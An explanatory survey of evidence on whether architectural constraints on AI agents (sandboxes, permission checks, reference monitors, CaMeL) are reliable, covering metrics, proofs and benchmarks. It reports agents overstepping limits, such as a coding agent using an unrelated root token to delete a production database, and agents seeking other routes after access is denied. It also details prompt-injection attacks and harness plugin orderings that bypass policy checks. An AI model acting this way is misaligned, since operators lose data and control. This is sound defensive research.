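# Evidence that architectural constraints on AI systems are reliable in operation, not only in simulated benchmarks

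## What an architectural constraint is and what it means to call one reliable

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools to read files, run commands, query databases and send messages. Its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. To limit those effects, the people who deploy agents can give the model written instructions, train it further, or change the software around it. An architectural constraint is a limit on an AI system's actions or information that the surrounding software enforces, regardless of what instructions the model receives or what it outputs. The enforcement layer is the software that checks proposed actions and allows, blocks or holds them.

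Architectural constraints are older than AI. An operating system, for example, stops an ordinary program from reaching protected resources whatever the program's code contains. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) models its agent design on this, separating the part of an agent that reasons from the part that acts. But an operating system isn't reliable just because it has such a rule. To judge its reliability, one would need to know how often the rule fails, under what use, and who counts the failures.

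### Three ways to protect a database

On April 24, 2026, the company PocketOS lost its production database. According to Security Boulevard's *Nobody Asked AI to Delete Anything* (2026), the founder was using Cursor, an AI coding assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The task was routine and took place in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files, found an access token for the hosting company Railway, and used it to delete the volume that held the live data.

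The simplest protection is to tell the agent not to take destructive actions. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that PocketOS's agent had instructions prohibiting destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Replit's coding agent likewise deleted a live database during a declared code freeze (Fortune, 2025). Instructions can still make such failures less frequent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of several models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes for the older model GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8 to 8.0 percent, and its rate of destructive actions from 2.9 percent to zero. But an instruction cannot guarantee a limit on what an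 agent does. Fokou attributes this to the model processing safety instructions and hostile text through the same attention mechanism, with nothing in its structure to mark which of them to trust.

Developers can also train an agent not to issue destructive commands. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a simulated user kept making edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the model earned reward for leaving those edits alone. Five months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI relied on training for this and had dropped the extra cautious prompting it used before. In a test that plants user changes where the agent is likely to overwrite them, GPT-5.6 Sol left them intact 83 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for GPT-5.5. Training changes how likely the model is to issue a destructive command, but it does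 not stop the command from running if the model issues one.

The remaining option is to give the agent no credential that can delete. If the agent sends a delete command anyway, the database will reject it. Of the three protections, only this one is an architectural constraint. It holds only if none of the credentials within the agent's reach can delete, including those the operator never meant to give it. In the PocketOS case, the agent could read a file containing a token that was meant only for managing web domains but carried root-level authority.

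### The main types, and some doubtful cases

The simplest architectural constraint is withholding tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns each agent to a tier with a fixed list of tools. Agents in the read-only tier can search and read files but have no command line, and a misconfigured agent produces an error at installation instead of running. A permission check examines each tool call when the agent makes it. In the same design, a "scribe" agent can write files only in the folders open to it, and the check rejects any attempt to write elsewhere. A sandbox restricts the whole process. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, runs by default without network access and can edit files only in the current workspace. A human approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it.

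Separation of roles by information access divides work among several agents and uses software to control what each may read and do. In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026), some agents propose decisions and others verify them before any action is taken. Each verifier receives the contract it must check as an external input, so it has no built-in standard of its own.

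Labels are a poor guide to what belongs in this list. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* also describes "hard constraints" that are MUST NOT rules in the system prompt. One prohibits an agent with command-line access from changing certain settings of the version-control program git. This is an instruction, because the rule itself does not stop the command if the model issues it.

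Checks that a second model performs are harder to classify. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems through which users set permissions for agents. The ways of enforcing those permissions range from relying on the agent to comply, through having a separate model judge each action or write the code that judges it, to having ordinary code or the user decide. Twelve of the 21 systems leave the decision to ordinary code or the user, which the survey calls deterministic enforcement. A judging model meets the definition of an architectural constraint because it sits outside the agent and its block takes effect whatever the agent outputs. But its verdicts are probabilistic, so the question of reliability is more pressing for it than for a missing credential.

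### Reliability as a probability

In engineering, reliability is the probability of performing as required, without failure, for a stated period or number of demands under stated conditions. A demand is one occasion on which the system, or the constraint, must do its job. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this vocabulary, developed over decades for conventional software, also applies to language models, although every term becomes harder to define. The unit of demand, for example, depends on what is being assessed. For an enforcement layer, the natural unit is one proposed tool call. For the agent as a whole, it may be a complete task, which can include failures along the way even when the final answer looks right. For a system that runs continuously, failures per hour may be a better measure.

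The operational profile is the set of demands and conditions a system meets in use, together with how often each occurs. A failure is any time the system does not provide the required service. The oracle is the procedure for deciding whether an outcome counts as a failure, and it can be wrong. For example, an oracle based only on Railway's access log would have classified the PocketOS deletion as an authenticated request that was correctly served.

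With these in hand, the probability of failure on demand is a weighted sum over all the kinds of demand, x:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of demand x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Safety engineers usually reserve the term for dangerous failures. Suppose that an enforcement layer has to stop an agent from deleting production data, that it recognises deletion commands sent to the database, and that it overlooks deletions sent through the hosting company's interface. Two teams use the same layer, with these invented frequencies:

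| Kind of demand | What the layer does | F(x) | P(x), team A | P(x), team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted reads and writes | Allows them | 0 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Deletion by database command | Blocks it | 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Deletion through the hosting interface | Lets it through | 1 | 0.002 | 0.050 |

For team A the sum is 0.950 × 0 + 0.048 × 0 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands. For team B it is 0.05, which is 25 times worse, although the code is the same. A test suite with equal numbers of the three kinds would give a failure rate of one third, which is wrong for both teams.

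The formula gives the chance of failure on the next demand. If demands arrive independently, team A's chance of getting through 500 of them without a failure is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37 percent. In its simple form, the formula also assumes a fixed configuration, a clean reset between demands, an accurate oracle, and a system that always responds to the same demand in the same way. When a model does the judging, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1. In practice nobody knows P(x) or F(x) exactly, and an estimate from a finite number of trials needs a confidence bound.

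Counting the holes in a constraint therefore does not measure its reliability. Zhao illustrates this with Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in some 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

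*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) defines reliability more broadly, as the consistent achievement of intended outcomes within acceptable bounds of safety, security and resource use, with evidence that failures are contained and recoverable. It also argues that reliability is chiefly a property of architecture. This is sensible design advice, but as a standard for evidence it comes close to assuming that architectural constraints are reliable, because the definition includes bounded sequences of actions and routes for human override. Under the narrower definition, a well-designed constraint could still turn out to be unreliable.

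Reliability is how often a system does its required job under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm, and security is protection against threats, including deliberate attack. A system with a low average failure rate can still be unsafe or insecure, because one rare failure can be catastrophic and an attacker can choose the cases in which the system fails.

### Missed violations and false blocks

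A constraint can fail by letting a forbidden action through, which is a missed violation, or by stopping a correct and permitted action, which is a false block. The missed-violation rate is a share of forbidden actions, while the false-block rate is a share of permitted ones. Of every 1,000 demands from team A, 50 are forbidden and the layer misses two of them, so its missed-violation rate is 4 percent. If the layer also stopped 19 of the 950 permitted actions, its false-block rate would be 2 percent, and counting both errors as failures would raise the probability of failure on demand from 0.002 to 0.021.

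A layer that blocks everything would miss no violations, but it would also stop all 950 permitted actions. A figure for blocked attacks therefore can't be interpreted without the figure for permitted actions blocked. Fokou gives both for PARALLAX in its default configuration, which blocked 98.9 percent of attacks in a set of 280 adversarial test cases with no false positives. The strictest configuration blocked 100 percent, but how good that is depends on how many permitted actions it also blocked. Tests of trained behaviour have the same problem. An agent that did nothing would score 100 percent for leaving user changes intact. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83 percent on that measure, but only 44 percent for leaving the changes intact and also completing the task correctly.

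Designers can accept more false blocks in exchange for fewer missed violations. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed enforcement layer, denies or defers any action that it cannot evaluate because of a fault, a timeout or missing information. Its own failures therefore become false blocks, which are surely the better error for a production database. But false blocks can also lead to missed violations. Michael and Roesner note that people often grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access, heard from users that they wanted to decide for themselves, and now lets them enable it project by project. When a command fails inside the local sandbox, the user can approve running it outside.

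### Three claims that need different evidence

"The constraint works" can mean that the mechanism enforces its rule, that the rule prevents the harm, or that the whole system does better with the constraint than without it. In the PocketOS deletion, the mechanism enforced its rule, but the rule did not prevent the harm. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company's programming interface had always run whatever operation an authenticated caller requested. The agent presented a valid token, and the rule allowed any holder of such a token to delete a volume immediately. Railway's own dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. The company recovered the database and has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the interface. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an agent can always obey a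 rule against contacting unapproved addresses and still send far too much to an approved one.

Even a well-designed and correctly enforced rule may not improve the whole system, because a blocked agent may look for another way to finish its task. OpenAI tested this in mostly low-stakes office tasks, without its product-level safeguards. After an access-denied error or a similar warning, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort looked for another way to finish in 64 percent of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 percent. The search that led to the PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch. A constraint that blocks one route can lead the agent to take a more harmful one, and the log for the blocked route will contain no violations.

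Evidence for the first claim comes from proofs, code inspection (including whether any action can bypass the checker), and direct attacks. Fokou's 280 cases are direct attacks that send tool calls straight to the execution boundary without involving a model. The result therefore does not depend on the model behaving well, but it also cannot show whether an agent still gets its work done. Even this first claim is less settled than one might expect, since Michael and Roesner found that none of their 21 systems has a proof that its enforcement is correct.

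Testing the second claim requires listing the routes by which the harm could happen and checking that list against incidents. Further testing of the mechanism will not help, because the mechanism never had to guard the routes that the rule omits. Testing the third requires an ablation, a comparison of the same system with and without one of its parts, that measures completed work as well as harm. OpenAI's comparison of models with and without the confirmation policy has this form, but that policy was an instruction. The equivalent test of an architectural constraint would require giving the agent the credential it lacks, and few operators will do that with a production database.

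## Proofs and design arguments: what can be shown without running the system

The strongest argument for architectural constraints does not depend on statistics. A model cannot use a function it does not have, however badly it reasons and whoever wrote the text it reads. If an agent has no way to delete a database, F(x) in the formula for the probability of failure on demand is 0 for every kind of demand, so the probability of that failure is 0 whatever the operational profile. The enforced separation of roles in the Perseverance Composition Engine, a system for writing tasks, is based on an argument of this kind.

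Testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof. Anderson (1972) pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a military computer and finds no way in, its client knows only that the system's security is unknown. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks fails as a security measure, because an attacker's job is to find the 1 percent it misses. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, but it is a proof about a description of the system, so it holds for the running system only if the two match.

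### Enforcement outside the model

Since neither prompts nor training can block an action, Fokou designed PARALLAX to treat the agent process as fully untrusted. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the agent through a planted instruction in a document, a poisoned memory or a long manipulative conversation. A separate process, the engine, holds the tools. The agent can only send it requests, and a validator inside the engine judges each one. PARALLAX also labels data by sensitivity as it moves through a task, and saves the existing state before a destructive action so the engine can undo it.

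This removes the need to assume that the model obeys, but it requires other assumptions. Fokou assumes that the attacker cannot run code on the host outside the agent system, alter the compiled engine, or compromise the pipeline that delivers it. The validator also has to judge correctly. Fixed rules settle most requests, and the harder ones go to classifiers and, within a budget, to a language model. In the default configuration, the validator let about three of the 280 test attacks pass.

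### The reference monitor

Anderson's study set out the general form of this idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program, so a barrier around the machine would not help. An AI agent with a command line is in much the same position as that user. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do.

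Anderson required that the mechanism be tamperproof, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough for complete analysis and testing. The Honeywell 635, a computer of the time, failed all three conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. The whole operating system could instead count as the mechanism, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Penetration teams had also repeatedly broken into the operating system.

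The validator in PARALLAX, a modern enforcement layer, is tamperproof in theory because it runs in its own process and its configuration is compiled into the code. A layer is not tamperproof, even in theory, if it reads its rules from a file the agent can edit.

Ensuring that a check runs on every access is harder. A layer that inspects database commands is bypassed when the agent contacts the hosting company directly. Some agents also get their checks from independently written plugins, and whether a check runs can depend on the order in which the plugins load.

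A list of tools is short enough to read, so withholding a tool easily meets the size requirement. A language model acting as judge fails it, because nobody can analyse its behaviour completely. Most enforcement code falls between the two.

Anderson also split the assurance into a proof that the abstract design is secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to that design. Neither covers user identification, physical security, communications or faulty hardware, which the study left to other measures. The PocketOS deletion was made with a valid token, so it falls under user identification.

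### CaMeL, step by step

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions contained in text it should only read, such as an email or a web page. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a defence built around the model, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

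1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second model, the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, here an email address.
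4. The interpreter tags that value with its sources and with who may read it. Since the address came out of an email, it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The planning model never reads that instruction and the program has no forwarding step, so the inbox isn't forwarded. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but no tags, was open to this second attack. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to stop it.

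In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) formally state that CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent's actions stay within a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but cannot add a new branch. Every tool call must also satisfy any security policies in force.

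The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy and someone has written suitable policies and keeps them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this policy work as a burden on users. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the approach to agents that operate a computer, adds the condition that the quarantined model must not control any part of the plan's flow.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a case where this condition failed. They reran CaMeL with its policy checks off and asked it to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded, even though the agent never left its plan.

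### The cost in completed tasks

In the same reruns, CaMeL completed fewer tasks with its policy checks on. Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks, and ran its 16 banking tasks three times each. With the checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs using the model GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 attacked runs with the checks off and in none of 588 with them on.

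In this benchmark, the policy checks roughly halved the work completed and stopped fewer than one attack in a hundred. Planning before reading any untrusted text had already defeated many of the others, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in the plan. The policies would look more worthwhile against an attacker who concentrated on the remaining 47 pairings.

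Other runs give different figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of the full benchmark in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival SecureClaw system completed 59. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 ordinary tasks. Some variation is expected, because the models and set-ups differed and a weak planning model fails tasks that the policies would allow. But in the *CaMeLoT* tests, both CaMeL and the paper's extension of it blocked 17 of the 97 tasks by enforcing their policies as written, even though none of those tasks contained an attack.

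Stronger planning models should recover some of this loss, but not all. CaMeL cannot handle a task whose required sequence of actions is written in untrusted data, because the planning model would have to read that data to plan.

### Later designs, and gaps in the original

Researchers now do some of the checking before the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the whole plan into a finite-state model, then use a model checker, which explores every path, to test it against rules about order and completion. One such rule lets an agent isolate a computer from the network only after someone has approved it. Their checker could reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) goes further and uses the standard compiler for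 the programming language Scala to check what an agent's code may do.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracked data. It marked a variable as secret only when it ran an assignment that depended on a secret. If a program left a variable unchanged because an account balance was high, the unchanged value revealed that the balance was high but was not marked as secret. The interpreter also treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into text. And because the loop that retries failed programs lies outside the interpreter, an attacker could learn one bit of a secret from whether each attempt was blocked. None of these gaps is visible in Willison's description of the design. CaMeL has no formal proof of soundness, and Debenedetti and colleagues called formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

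Garby and colleagues' design comes with a proof of correct enforcement, unlike the permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed. They define a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and prove a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing the secret inputs cannot change what an outsider sees, and changing the untrusted inputs cannot change what the trusted parts do. The property does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and it covers the same interpreter that calls the model.

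An agent built on this foundation completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. To do the task, the agent's plan had to mark the file as trustworthy, which the language permits as an explicit step. In both runs, the agent paid the attacker even though the theorem held.

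Guarantees can also disappear when designers connect protected agents to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary on Slack, but a planted entry in the database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The plans of the coordinator and the database agent did not change. But the coordinator put the summary, which included the planted text, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as its user's instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

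Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, that protecting each agent separately leaves this weakness in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and none with the repair. Reasoning about the design has an advantage over an average score because it exposed a route that an attacker could use on purpose, even though the 0.2 percent makes separate protection look nearly adequate.

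### Bugs in software that had a proof

Formal verification has a longer record outside AI. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, built test cases and simulated bad conditions such as duplicated network packets and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

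| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proven part to the network and disk | 11 | A line break inside a client's data made the server run extra commands |
| The specification | 2 | With duplicate detection disabled, the program still passed verification |
| The verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the tool reported that any program was correct |
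| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for them. Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year, but those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the counts are not directly comparable. The study also covered only three research prototypes, which may still contain undiscovered bugs.

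The pattern applies well to the agent designs. The faulty connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools were each roughly a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Yet nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could crash or hang a server. In an agent, the corresponding parts are the tool wrappers, the labels on data sources and the retry loop. The line-break bug closely resembles prompt injection, because the server treated a client's data as commands.

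### When routine operations remove a protection

An agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, keeps track of the task and applies the checks. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, asked whether protections survive ordinary use of this software. They studied five released harnesses, analysed the source code of fourteen independently written plugins in their main sample, and ran ten of those plugins.

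In most runs the researchers scripted the model's actions and the operator's replies, so that only the operation under test varied. In the main experiment, the model proposed five file edits. A policy service would block one of them, allow two and refer two to the operator. If asked, the operator approved the forbidden edit. The researchers then matched the records for each edit to see whether the policy had evaluated it before the file changed. An unchanged file alone does not show that the policy blocked the edit, because another plugin may have stopped it.

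On DeepSeek Harness, one plugin consulted the policy service and another asked the operator for approval. The harness ran them in the order they had registered and stopped once one returned an answer, so if the approval plugin ran first, an approved edit never reached the policy. Xia and colleagues put the policy plugin first, then switched it from observing to enforcing as its documentation describes. The switch re-registered the plugin at the back of the queue, so approved edits then bypassed the policy.

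| Harness and condition | Edits evaluated by the policy, per process | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, policy arranged first, observing | 1 of 1 | 2 |
| After the switch to enforcing | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| After a fresh start in enforcing mode | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| After turning the approval plugin off and on | 5 of 5 | 3 |
| After the next switch | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| OpenCode, after a start or a reload | 5 of 5 | 2 |
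| After the operator answered "always allow" | 0 of 1 | 4 |
| After the operator revoked that permission | 3 of 3 | 2 |

The fresh starts failed even though the configuration file listed the policy plugin first. In a further 32 starts with no research code inside the harness, the policy was missing from the path every time. The loss also occurred when five live models chose their own actions instead of following a script. With the approval plugin active, the policy evaluated all 28 of their file reads but none of their 28 edits.

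The OpenCode loss had a different cause. Its reviewing plugin checks only requests that still need approval, so a saved permission let later edits through unchecked, including a forbidden one. The plugin worked as documented, but it was a mistake to rely on it to check every edit.

A check can also lose information it needs. Airlock, a DeepSeek Harness plugin, tracks which material came from untrusted sources. Changing where it wrote its log made the harness replace the running copy. The new copy had no record of the earlier source, so an edit that should have been stopped went ahead. One repair preserved Airlock's source labels when the harness condensed a long conversation, but it failed the next time the harness replaced the plugin.

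The constraints held in some arrangements. Moving the approval question to the harness's own prompt, after all the plugins had run, kept the policy in the execution path despite the same switch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a local rule still blocked a destructive command after the operator had saved a permission.

Xia and colleagues chose their cases to expose different ways in which protections can fail, and some of the DeepSeek Harness releases were developer previews. The run counts therefore don't measure how often operators lose a protection in practice. The runs do show that two installations with the same plugins and the same final settings can differ in whether the policy runs, depending on what someone did to them earlier. Inspecting the code or the settings alone would miss that difference.

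### Which claims a proof can settle

A proof can settle only one of the three claims that "the constraint works" can express, namely that the mechanism enforces its rule, and only as modelled. This is still valuable because a proof can cover every case, which no test suite could do. Garby and colleagues' theorem covers every program their language can express, including code a model writes during the task. But developers must still label the data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

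A proof cannot establish that the rule prevents the harm, because that depends on the world outside the system. A model checker can find a plan that violates a rule, but it cannot detect that a rule is missing. IronFleet's proof, for example, was valid for a specification that did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. A proof also cannot show that the constraint is configured and active today. A sandbox proven to isolate perfectly gives no protection if someone has connected it to the internet by mistake.

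Testing the remaining claim, that the whole system does better with the constraint, requires running the system. Even then, success at the task does not show whether the constraint was applied. Xia and colleagues had a model add a feature to a program, and its work passed all 390 of the program's existing tests under both arrangements of the approval step. With the approval question after the plugins, the policy evaluated all 44 of the model's attempts to edit files or run commands once enforcement was on, but with the approval plugin in front, it evaluated none of 19.

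## Simulated benchmarks: how constrained agents perform in test environments

A simulated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an agent carries out with imitation tools, data and users. Researchers can run the tasks with and without a constraint to test whether it helps the agent complete more work or do less harm, which a proof cannot establish.

### One booking, from request to database check

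In the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. Each setting has a database, tools for reading and changing it, a written policy, and a list of tasks (115 for the shop and 50 for the airline). A second language model plays the customer. It has private instructions about what the customer wants, and the agent has to find this out by asking.

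In one airline task, the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly from New York to Seattle on May 20. Her instructions specify an economy seat, a departure no earlier than 11 a.m., three bags and no insurance. She wants to pay with two travel certificates, worth $100 and $250. If the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The airline's policy allows only one certificate per booking.

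The agent, running on GPT-4o, asked for her user ID, looked up her profile and searched for direct flights. The two it found left too early, so it searched for connecting flights and offered two. She chose the cheaper one, at $255, and asked to use both certificates. The agent explained that it could accept only one, proposed taking $250 from the larger certificate and $5 from the card, and made the booking once she agreed.

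When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the one a correct booking would have produced. The flights, passenger, payments, bags and insurance must all match. If the task requires the agent to tell the customer something, the program also searches the agent's messages for it. The rest of the wording doesn't affect the result, so nobody has to grade the conversation.

This check is fast and consistent, but Yao and colleagues point out that a correct database is necessary, not sufficient, for success. For example, an agent that made the right booking without first asking for confirmation would pass despite breaking the policy.

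Some of the rules in τ-bench are already architectural constraints. For example, the tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But the airline's cancellation tool does not check whether the policy allows the cancellation. That rule is only an instruction in the policy text, so researchers can measure what happens when they turn it into a constraint.

Mistakes in a simulated flight booking don't affect real travelers, so researchers can run tests that an airline could hardly run on its customers. They can remove a safeguard to see what difference it makes, repeat each task many times, and write tasks in which the customer pushes for something forbidden.

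Repeating a task also shows how consistent an agent is. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with c successes in n recorded attempts, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 80 percent for k = 1, 60 percent for k = 2 and zero for k = 5.

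### Checks that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) implements four airline rules as checks in code. Before a tool changes the database, each check reads the proposed call and the current records, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One check blocks cancellations that the policy forbids. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read.

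The researchers ran all 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with and without the checks. Most of their runs used GPT-4o mini, a small, now dated model.

| Agent | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, first experiment | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat with new random seeds | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) |
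| GPT-5.2 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) |

The gain for GPT-4o mini is convincing because it was almost the same in the larger repeat. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker, since the researchers did not repeat that test and the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

CaMeL's policy checks made it harder for agents to finish their work, but checks that block actions helped in these airline tasks, partly because the correct outcome is sometimes to refuse the customer. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. More generally, 78 percent of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed in GPT-4o mini left the database wrong without producing any error message. When a check rejects an action, the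 database stays intact and the agent can try something else.

Most of the gain came from tasks where a check blocked something, as we would expect if the checks caused it. In those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's successes rose from 18 to 43 out of 130. In the other 24 tasks, they rose from 56 to 62 out of 120, which could easily be chance. The agent also became more consistent, with its pass^5 score rising from 8 to 26 percent.

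The individual checks varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all the gain. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were part of the reference solution. In a test of five candidate checks, removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate slightly, while removing any one of the others raised it.

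These checks can help only if the tools would otherwise allow the forbidden action. In the shop setting, where the tools already enforce many of their own rules, successes went from 40 to 37 in 64 runs when similar checks were added. The gain also depends on which tasks are tested. It was 30 percentage points on eight airline tasks selected for this type of failure, compared with 12.4 on all 50.

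This is good evidence that the whole system does better with the constraint, at least in this setting. The researchers wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so a fresh set would be a stronger test. They also did not separate the effect of blocking from that of the explanation sent to the agent, so some of the gain may come from a well-timed instruction.

### Blocking unsafe steps without safe completion

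*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a less encouraging result called the verifier tax. In one experiment, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings, even though 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes. It gives the finding its lowest grade of certainty because the finding comes from a single unreplicated study.

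That study is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,970 runs of τ-bench with two small open models. In the baseline design, the model's tool calls run immediately. In the other two designs, the same model also plans the work and acts as a verifier, checking each proposed action before it runs. The stricter design adds the policy rules to the verifier's prompt. The agent can revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in a row the software runs the last proposal anyway. The verifier is therefore not quite an architectural constraint, although the software overrode it in only 28 runs.

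Sah and colleagues counted a success as safe if the final database was correct and an audit program found no violation along the way.

| Model and setting | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, stricter verifier | Safe successes, stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
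| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The survey's summary leaves out the baseline. Almost no runs succeeded safely even without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate of safe success. The largest improvement, for GLM-4-9B in the airline setting, was from about one safe success in 150 runs to seven.

The 94 percent figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop setting, where the audit found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 percent of runs. Even if every run without a verifier contained such an identifier, the verifier still let one through in about nine in ten of the runs it checked. This is most likely because the verifier and the audit checked for different things. Sah and colleagues observe that a verifier reading text has difficulty distinguishing database identifiers from ones the model invented.

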